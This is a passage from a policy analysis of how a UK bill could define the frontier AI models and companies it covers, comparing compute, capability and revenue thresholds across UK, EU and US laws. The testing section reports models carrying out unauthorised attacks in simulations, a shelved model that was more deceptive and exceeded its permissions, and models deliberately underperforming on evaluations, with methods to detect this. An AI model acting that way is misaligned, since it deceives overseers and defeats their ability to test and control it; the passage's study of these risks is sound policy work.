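To produce these figures, they projected the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share of the total.

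When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within their 90% intervals. This gives only limited support, because they had used data from the same years to build the method. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions rest on only six data points. Epoch's database also leaves out less notable models, which makes the forecasts more likely to be too low. The totals exclude versions that other companies have modified, but include models released only in China, which a UK bill would not cover unless somebody supplied them in the UK. The forecast dates from April 2025, so ministers would need a new count before choosing a threshold.

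The totals also exaggerate the work that a release trigger would create, because they include old models. Going by the increase in the median from one year to the next, about 32 new models would pass 10^25 during 2026, and about 17 would pass 10^26. If each spent thirty days with AISI, the institute would be testing two to three models at a time under the lower threshold and one to two under the higher. By 2028 it would be testing about four at a time under the lower threshold and three under the higher. Substantial updates would raise these numbers, as would several companies launching in the same month. Even so, an institute with over a hundred technical experts could plan for that number of tests.

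These figures count models rather than companies, so they don't show whether the bill would keep Labour's promise to regulate a "handful" of companies. The higher threshold would presumably cover fewer companies, since fewer can afford training runs of that size, but Kumar and Manning expect the number to grow.

### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest amount of training compute used for any model so far. In their median forecast, a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that amount would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth. Raising the cutoff to roughly a third would reduce this to six to eight a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around such numbers, and a relative threshold fits Labour's phrase "most powerful", which is also relative.

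The rule has two serious drawbacks. Developers would have to know how much compute their biggest competitor had used, and many companies keep this secret. The regulator could publish a figure every three months, but it would need reliable information from foreign companies.

The other drawback is that one very large training run could exempt every other developer's new models from the law. If the largest model so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, the rule would cover new models above 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained one with 8 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 8 × 10^26, and a competitor could release a new model trained with as much compute as the previous largest without any duties. That model might be just as good at finding weaknesses in hospital software as it would have been before the threshold rose. A relative threshold is sensible if the danger comes from a model being ahead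 of everyone else's defences, but not if it comes from what the model can do.

### Capable models that stay below the threshold

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date because more models pass it each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and because better methods let developers build dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also leave more dangerous models uncovered.

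Developers get more from the same compute by improving their data, training techniques and model design. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 would then match one that took 2 × 10^26 in 2026, but California's threshold would cover only the older model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) treats such gains as evidence that compute thresholds are futile, and warns that policies based only on compute may fail to limit the spread of risky models.

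One proposed remedy is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency. An early version of California's SB 1047 took a similar approach, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This might have worked badly. Epoch's data contained no released model of that size in 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare theirs with. The standard would also have stayed at the 2024 level, so more and more ordinary models would have met it as the technology improved.

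Distillation is harder to deal with, because most of the computation that makes the small model capable happens during the large model's training. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model with 200 billion active parameters. The large model then generates 5 trillion tokens of examples, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a small model with 20 billion active parameters on those examples takes another 6 × 10^23. Even under a European rule that counts synthetic data, the small model's total is only 2.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Counting the large model's training as well would bring the small model within the law, but it would also bring in every minor model trained on any of a large model's output.

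New York's abandoned clause was narrower, because it covered a smaller model only if its capabilities were similar to the larger model's. A UK bill could adopt the clause, but somebody would have to measure the similarity. The regulator would also need to know where the training data came from. A developer that had used its own large model to produce the data should have records of this, but a competitor that had collected millions of answers from a public chat product would have good reason not to admit it.

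Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A user can ask for a quick answer or let the model work on a problem for hours, trying different approaches and checking the results. If the quick answer takes 1,000 tokens and the long attempt takes a million, the long attempt uses at least a thousand times as much computing, but the training total is the same. A criminal with enough money could therefore use a model below the threshold to get results that its developer never saw in short tests. Parliament could not solve this by adding customers' use to the total, because a weak but popular model would soon pass any threshold.

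Long reinforcement learning is easier to include, since the developer controls it and knows how much compute it uses. California and New York already count it. But if duties apply at release, the bill must also cover models that cross the threshold afterwards. A developer might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning over the next three months. The total would then exceed 10^26, but customers would already have the model. The bill should treat the update that takes a model over the threshold as a new release, even if the developer doesn't rename the model and the change in ability looks small.

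### Compute as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues describe a compute threshold as a filter that should lead to closer examination. Supporters of such thresholds do not claim that they measure danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. It also warns that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. For example, a developer that wants to avoid the bill could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and improve its data instead.

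The objections are strong enough to rule out compute as the only test, but a poor filter may still be worth having if it is easy to apply and the regulator can correct its mistakes. Covering a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model will complain and can present evidence, as it can in the EU, but the regulator may not know that a missed model exists until somebody has used it to do harm. This is a reason to set a low threshold for duties that cost little to meet and a higher one for duties that cost a lot.

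A UK bill could require developers to notify the regulator before releasing any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and to give AISI thirty days' access if the model used more than 10^26. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the regulator would have received about 32 notices in 2026, and AISI would have tested about 17 of those models. If Mistral had trained Large 4 on 40 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral would have to notify the regulator but would not automatically have to wait for a test. After receiving the notice, the regulator could ask for evidence of dangerous abilities and require a test if necessary.

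This arrangement would still miss the distilled model in the earlier example, which is below both thresholds. Lowering the first threshold to 10^24 would cover it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls that level the most cautious choice but warns of unnecessary burdens. One likely reason is that it would cover many more models. According to Kumar and Manning, Epoch's data already contained 19 models above 10^24 in 2023, compared with four above 10^25. The bill would do better to use tests of dangerous ability to identify exceptional small models than to collect notices about all the ordinary ones.

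*Data-Centric AI Governance* points out that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. This secrecy is a smaller problem than critics suggest, because a law can require developers to give the regulator the figure in confidence. Developers already need the figure to plan a training run and pay for it. The regulator would check it against the hardware only when it looked wrong.

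### How Parliament could let the threshold change

A compute threshold that seems high when Parliament debates a bill may be ordinary by the time the law takes effect. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still described 10^26 as above the frontier. A month later, Epoch had counted two models above that figure. If only another Act could change the threshold, one set in Britain in 2027 might stay in force for years after it was outdated.

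Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would have no effect until Congress approved it by joint resolution. California also leaves the decision to legislators. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition. The EU can act more quickly because the Commission can amend the threshold itself to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

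SB 1047 shows the risk of making only part of a definition adjustable. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, models trained with well over 10^26 operations could have fallen below the cost requirement, and only a new law could have brought them back into scope.

A British bill could put the starting threshold in a schedule and let ministers replace it by regulations. The rule on what counts towards a model's training compute should stay in the main text, because developers need it to be stable and it does not go out of date as models grow. The bill could also require the regulator to publish a yearly review, with advice from AISI and a new count of the models above and below the threshold.

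California's criteria for its annual review would suit Britain too. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and what thresholds are used elsewhere. A British threshold of 7 × 10^25 operations might fit the evidence slightly better than 10^26, but developers would have to track it alongside those of California and the EU.

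The date of any change to the threshold matters more if duties apply at release than if they begin with training. Suppose ministers lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations on 10 June, and a developer had planned a 1 July release for a model trained with 7 × 10^25. The developer would already have missed the deadline for giving AISI thirty days' access before release. The bill could avoid this by applying a lower threshold only to models released at least ninety days after ministers announce it, unless the regulator considers a model an immediate danger.

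Raising the threshold could exclude a model that was covered at release and that millions of people still use. If the developer no longer had to report incidents and retest major updates, the regulator would lose information about a model that was no safer than before. The higher threshold should therefore apply only to new releases, and duties on existing models should continue until the regulator agrees to end them.

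## Defining the models by what they can do

A capability threshold applies a law's duties to models that reach a set level of some ability, usually a dangerous one. It is closer to Parliament's concerns than training compute is, and it still works when developers learn to build the same ability with less compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out its main limit, which is that a model's capabilities generally can't be measured until it has been trained. This makes it a poor way to decide who must report the start of a training run. It suits duties that apply at release much better, because by then there is a finished model to test.

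### Three kinds of capability threshold

An absolute threshold covers a model if it can give serious help with a specified harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered models that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

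Developers use absolute thresholds in their own safety frameworks, which set out the precautions that different abilities require. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only the goal.

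A British drafter could copy two rules from Biden's order. It covered models that someone could easily modify to reach the dangerous level, and it applied regardless of any safeguards the developer had added for customers. Both rules matter most for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

An absolute threshold has the advantage of staying fixed as models improve. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. But as the technology spreads, more companies will have models that pass the threshold, and Labour promised to regulate only a "handful".

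A relative threshold compares a model with its competitors. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A statute using this definition would have to specify what "today" means. If it meant 2023, the definition would now cover many ordinary models. If it meant the day of release, the duties would not apply to a model slightly less capable than the best one.

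A drafter could fix this by covering any model within a stated margin of the leader, but would then have to choose what to measure, since a model might rank ninth overall and first in biology. A relative capability threshold also shares the main drawback of a relative compute threshold, because a model can stop being covered when a competitor releases a more capable one.

An outcome-based threshold describes the damage a system could cause without specifying which abilities would cause it. Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill uses this kind of threshold. He introduced the bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, published the text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. That text defines a superintelligence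 as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

The verbs in the definition cover very different levels of ability. Neutralising the army is far harder than circumventing the police, which ordinary fraudsters do every day. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to break into government networks unaided already meets the definition, and the developer would reply that the damage would not be serious enough.

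Testing a model against this definition would also be hard, because nobody can safely find out whether a model could defeat the armed forces. ControlAI's draft addresses this by listing four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A model has one of these skills only if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improves such a skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. In practice, the outcome-based definition therefore depends on a set of absolute thresholds.

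Other drafts use different outcomes. Sobel has also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. Under its definition, as described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a superintelligence must be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. This is narrower than the definition in his own bill because a system has to meet all three conditions. In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would cover a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The comparison with humans adds a difficulty, because models already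 exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do.

Sobel's bill was due on 13 November for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles. It is unclear whether the Commons reached it that day. The government had already refused to support it, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

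### What British governments have said

The most detailed official statement on how to identify the models is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the consultation response that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in February 2024. In it, the government predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for highly capable general-purpose systems. One flaw in such a model can cause harm in many sectors at once, and no existing regulator's remit covers all of those sectors.

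The response proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly as AI advanced. At first, they could use forecasts of a model's capabilities based on its training compute and on "capability benchmarking", which meant testing for abilities in particular areas of risk. The government thought these two measures together predicted capabilities reasonably well "at least for the time being", and that it might need a range of thresholds.

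It also asked what a "compound threshold" would look like, but did not say how it would combine the two parts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and it does alarmingly well on a test of biological knowledge. The model would not be covered if the law required both more than 10^26 operations *and* a high score, but the developer would have duties if either condition were enough.

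The 2024 plan left out narrow systems, such as a model that only designs proteins, though the government said it might need to add them later. Biden's order set a separate compute threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. An absolute capability threshold could cover both narrow and general models with one rule, because it would depend only on whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Parliament would still have to decide whether a small protein model is one of the "most powerful" models that Labour promised to regulate.

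Sunak lost the July 2024 election, so his government's proposals do not bind Labour, whose ministers have said less. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had defined a threshold of dangerous capability, including for chemical and biological weapons, that would trigger action. In his reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said his department did not set thresholds in other departments' areas. He named the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, but did not say whether any of them had set one.

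A developer could not tell from the answer what would make the government act. There may have been no threshold, or the government may have kept it secret. The first of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November was the need to define harms and acceptable risks. 10 Downing Street has since announced that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may fill part of that gap.

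One good reason to keep some of the detail secret is that a published test of whether a model can help someone make nerve agents could show a criminal which steps matter most. But developers cannot comply with a threshold they do not know. The bill could name the harms and state in general terms how much help is too much, and AISI could give developers the detailed tests in confidence.

### How to avoid testing every model

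A capability threshold can easily become circular. Suppose a bill requires developers to give AISI access to any model with dangerous cyber abilities. A developer that has not looked for such abilities can say it has no evidence of them, and AISI cannot get the evidence without access to the model. The 2024 response acknowledged that developers do not always know what a model can do before testing it. The rule would also reward developers for not testing, because a company that tested its model thoroughly would take on duties that a careless competitor avoided.

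Testing every model before release would end the circularity, but would bury AISI in translation tools and student projects. A two-step rule avoids both problems by attaching the duty to be tested to something the developer already knows. The test result then decides whether heavier duties apply. With the compute thresholds suggested earlier, it might work like this:

| Step | Question | Consequence |
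|---|---|---|
| Filter | Did training take more than 10^26 operations? Or did it take more than 10^25, with a high score on a short screening test? | The developer must give AISI access before release |
| Test | Can the model give serious help with a harm named in the bill? | The developer must meet extra conditions, such as stronger safeguards or a restricted launch |

The screening test would be an automated set of questions and tasks that takes about a day. The score at which a model is sent to AISI should be low enough that some harmless models are sent too. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 15 new models would fall between the two compute thresholds in 2026. Suppose three of them are dangerous. A high cutoff might send four models to AISI, including two of the dangerous ones, while a lower cutoff might send nine, including all three. AISI would have to test five more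 models under the lower cutoff, but under the higher one a dangerous model would reach the public without a full test.

The two-step rule would still miss a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 operations, such as a small model distilled from a large one. The regulator would need the power to call in any model it reasonably suspects of being dangerous, perhaps after a warning from a researcher or a foreign government. Without that power, the bill would have the same weakness as a compound threshold joined by "and", which excludes any model that fails one of its tests.

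*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses another solution, defining the models by what regulators do not yet know about them. American law on toxic chemicals takes this approach. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made or are making in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new.

AISI could keep a similar list of models it has assessed, and a new model would need a test only if it was clearly more capable than any on the list. This avoids the circularity because the model would be tested on the grounds that its capabilities are unknown, and AISI would not have to test ten similar models. But someone would still have to judge whether the model is "clearly more capable", probably from its compute and scores from a few quick tests. The list would work better for exempting familiar models from the full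 test than as the main definition.

### How the EU combines capability with compute

The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its most advanced class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The test is therefore relative and very close to the Bletchley definition. The Act calls for evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

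The Act's presumption based on training compute saves the Commission from running that evaluation on every model. It also largely removes the circularity, because a developer that has not tested its model has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

Below the compute threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

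- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results in benchmarks and other evaluations, including how far the model can act by itself and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
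- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not weight its criteria or set a pass mark, so the Commission can bring in a small distilled model because of its test results, even though it has few parameters and took little compute to train. The Act also allows the Commission to act on a model's impact as well as its capabilities, which is why the last two criteria are unrelated to ability. A mediocre model with a huge number of users could therefore qualify.

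Britain could borrow the presumption and the expert alert with few changes. The relative test is less suitable, because a developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model lags behind the leading models, even if it could still break into a hospital's network. To rebut a British presumption, a developer should have to show that its model cannot give serious help with any of the named harms.

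### The limits of testing

Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than proving that it can. Suppose AISI asks a model to break into a simulated hospital network 20 times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 14% of attempts would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so AISI could not confidently put the true success rate below about 14%. To put it below 1% with the same confidence, AISI would need to see about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate is useful to a criminal who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

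The result also depends on the tools and time testers give the model. A model that fails when it can only write text may succeed with a code editor, a list of known software flaws and another day to work. Attackers can keep trying long after the perhaps thirty days AISI has to test a model before release. The bill should therefore require tests with the best tools available and without the safeguards applied to customers, and treat a narrow failure as a warning that the model might succeed after release.

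Tests of whether a model helps people make weapons are also limited because testers can't let volunteers make one. Testers can instead give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do on harmless tasks that need similar skills. This measures how much difference the model makes on those tasks, but experts then have to judge how well success on them predicts success at making a weapon.

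Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI suspected this when GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A model that identifies a scenario as simulated might do things it would avoid in real use, and so look more dangerous than it is. For a capability threshold, the greater danger is that a model fails on purpose, because its low score would exempt it from the bill's duties. Testers can look for signs of this by comparing scores on disguised and undisguised versions of the same task, or by training the model briefly on the task to see whether its score rises sharply.

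AISI's result concerns what the model did without being asked, whereas a capability threshold measures what a model can do when someone is trying to get the most out of it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its permissions, and a model can have either fault without being more capable. A bill that used only a capability threshold could treat two equally able models alike even if one regularly ignored instructions. Parliament could deal with this by using the capability test to decide which models are covered and having the regulator consider their behaviour when it sets the conditions for release.

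Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Once every new model scores 98%, a threshold of 80% covers them all. American export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the government had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A UK bill should leave the names and pass marks of tests to regulations or guidance but describe the harm in the Act, since what counts as serious help with a nerve agent will not change much.

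### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, treated that model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, as a precaution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model, and it began the rollout two days later.

OpenAI released the model even though it had crossed the threshold. It trained the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. This is a sensible use of a capability threshold, which can determine what precautions a release needs without banning it. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it and chose the precautions.

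These dates also show how much a bill's wording would matter. If duties began when a developer *found* that its model had a dangerous ability, OpenAI's would have started two days before the rollout. If they began when it *could not rule out* the ability, they would have started 27 days before, nearly the 30 days that AISI would need. The second wording would also encourage companies to test, because a company that has done no testing cannot rule anything out. To stop this wording from covering every model indefinitely, the bill could let a developer rule out an ability by completing tests that the regulator specifies.

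In June, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both statements can be true, because a model may help a well-funded group make a known weapon without being able to help anyone invent a new one. On Anthropic's own evidence, a law that covered serious help to any attacker would include Mythos 5, but a law limited to novel weapons would not. It is unclear whether the wording of Biden's order would include it, since that example concerned non-experts and a well-funded group can hire experts. Ministers would have to choose between these versions, and their choice could matter more than the accuracy of the test.

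### Who should make the finding

The developer can make the finding earliest, because it has the model throughout training and knows it best. But it also has a commercial reason to avoid a finding of danger, which can delay a launch. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company will sometimes act against its commercial interest, but other companies may be less candid. Companies also define their levels differently, so one company's "High" can't be compared with another's CB-2. The Commons committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the ten gaps it identifies.

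AISI is more independent, but it can currently test only what companies choose to show it. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, ministers could check a developer's finding without waiting for a frontier AI bill.

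Even with full access, AISI would be unwise to certify models as harmless. According to the 2024 response, AISI did not aim to declare any system "safe", because the available techniques might not justify it. AISI could more honestly report that it has *not detected* a dangerous ability, and the law should let the regulator reopen that finding when better tests become available.

ControlAI's draft would in effect leave the final decision to the criminal courts. Ministers could prescribe tests and thresholds, but the results would count only as evidence, and a jury might have to decide between experts who disagreed about whether a skill had materially improved. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by gaming a test. But a company could follow every prescribed test and still be unsure whether it had broken a law with penalties of up to life imprisonment. For a routine duty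 before release, developers need a decision they can rely on.

The developer should probably make the first finding, using methods the regulator has approved, and have a named executive sign it. AISI would repeat the most important tests. If the two disagreed, the stricter finding would stand until the regulator decided, and the developer could appeal. Knowingly giving false results should be an offence, as concealing information already is under the draft.

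This depends on AISI being able to test the model. If another government forbids that, as the White House reportedly did in September, the regulator has only the developer's finding. The bill could then presume the model is over the threshold until the regulator has seen results from a tester it trusts, possibly an American one.

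## Defining the companies, and letting ministers name who is covered

Compute and capability thresholds apply to individual models. Parliament could instead choose which companies to regulate and apply the bill's duties to whatever models they build, which is closer to Labour's promise about a "handful of companies". The bill could define those companies, for example by their revenue, or let a minister or regulator name them.

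### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, because frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. A medicine does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous, so financial regulators supervise the bank as a whole.

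Part of their case is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to guard a secret algorithm that would let a hostile state train its own powerful models, or might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be very good at working by itself but lack secret information about biological weapons that a much weaker model has, and both could pass if they were tested separately before release.

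A company test also removes the need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in its models. It would report separately whenever it made a decision likely to increase the models' abilities substantially, whether it called the result an update or a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise a company-based definition less often. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

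Spending can also be hard to measure. Suppose a company spends $1.3 billion on AI, including $400 million on choosing which adverts to show people. Only the other $900 million would count, and the company's published accounts might not separate the two. But the regulator could demand an audited figure, and auditors know more about dividing up costs than about counting FLOP.

A UK bill that used a company test but still applied its duties at release would have a stable list of developers, but it would lose much of the test's other benefit. Duties at release would miss risks that arise when no release is planned, such as an employee stealing an algorithm. The bill would also still need a threshold to exclude those developers' weaker models. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which the law covers all the risky activities of any developer that trains one model above a compute threshold.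 They think this could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Revenue tests in American laws and bills

California's SB 53 already combines the two kinds of test. Anyone who trains a model above its compute threshold is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The California Legislature's text defines an affiliate as anyone who, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

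Suppose a laboratory earned $60 million in 2026 and its parent, a supermarket chain, earned $2 billion. If the laboratory trains a frontier model, it is a large developer under SB 53 throughout 2027, because its parent's revenue is added to its own. If the supermarket chain owned only a fifth of the laboratory and did not control it, only the laboratory's $60 million would count. SB 53 does not define control, so people could dispute whether a minority investor with several board seats has it.

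SB 53 requires frontier developers below its revenue threshold to report on their models and on critical safety incidents, although CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developers reach the threshold. Developers that reach the threshold have heavier duties, and the clause on civil penalties applies only to them. A smaller developer that never publishes its model report breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

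Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million. They raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final votes. The increase exempted a developer with revenues of $300 million from the heavier duties, even though its models had not changed.

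Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those spending more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended Act instead copies California's revenue test, including the rule on affiliates. The change matters most for laboratories funded by investors. One that spends $3 billion on computing and sells nothing would have been a large developer under the original Act but is not under the amended one.

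New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption.

| Law, bill or proposal | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | In force since 1 January 2026 |
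| New York RAISE Act, original | More than $5 million of compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | $500 million revenue test, according to CSIS | Under discussion in June 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | More than $5 million of compute on a model and more than $100 million in total over 12 months, according to CSIS | Under discussion in June 2026 |
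| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | Proposal |

Illinois approved a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. CSIS reports that it requires outside evaluation, which California and New York do not, but gives no revenue figure for it.

At federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, but had not yet introduced it in Congress. It would require "large frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents and would stop states from passing their own laws on the development of frontier models. States could still regulate models after deployment. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives no revenue threshold, so the draft may share only the term "large frontier developers" with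 California's test.

### Small firms and rearranged groups

The most serious objection to a company test is that a small firm can release a dangerous model. It might distil one from a larger model, or strip the safeguards from a model it has downloaded. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In SB 53, which he signed a year later, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

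An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. If less well-resourced developers had become dangerous, the attorney general could only have reported this to the legislature, and adding them would have required new legislation. The final Act dropped the power to adjust the definition.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit they don't have a very good answer to how the law should treat the many developers behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies first. This is a reasonable argument for including a company test, but not for relying on it alone.

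Revenue is a poor sign of risk. It measures what customers paid last year, and a company that suddenly makes a great advance may have had hardly any customers. Applying duties at release makes this problem worse, because a start-up's first release could be the one that poses the risk, and the revenue from it would not count until the following January. Spending on computing is a better test for such a company, which has to spend the money before it has a model to release. A UK bill could cover developers that meet either test.

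A developer might also put its research in one company and its sales in another, so that neither passes the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this, for example through the common control tests in banking law. They expect such attempts to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

This is convincing for shell companies but less so for genuine partnerships. Two technology groups might each own half of a laboratory and have a veto over its decisions. Under a rule like California's, both could claim that they did not control it. Parliament could prevent this by also counting the revenue of any company that supplies more than, say, a quarter of the laboratory's money or computing power.

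### Regulations and designation in British law

An Act of Parliament often leaves details to regulations, which ministers make later under a power in the Act. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House votes against them within a fixed period, usually 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to approve them. Under either procedure, Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them. Some Acts let ministers change the Act itself by regulations, which lawyers call a Henry VIII power. Ministers would need this power to replace a compute threshold set in a schedule to the Act.

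Designation is more specific because the duties apply to a company once a minister or regulator decides that it, by name, meets the conditions in the Act. The company then knows it is covered and can challenge the decision in court. Two recent British laws show how long each method takes.

### How the competition authority designates a company

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a technology company "strategic market status". The procedure has five main steps:

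1. The CMA opens an investigation into a particular digital activity, such as internet search. It must have reasonable grounds to think that the company may qualify.
2. It checks that the company's group has a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK.
3. It decides whether the activity has a sufficient link to the UK, and whether the company has substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance.
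4. It publishes a proposed decision and consults on it.
5. It makes a final decision within nine months of opening the investigation, or up to three months later if there are special reasons.

A designation lasts five years. It allows the CMA to impose rules on the company's conduct, but each rule needs its own consultation.

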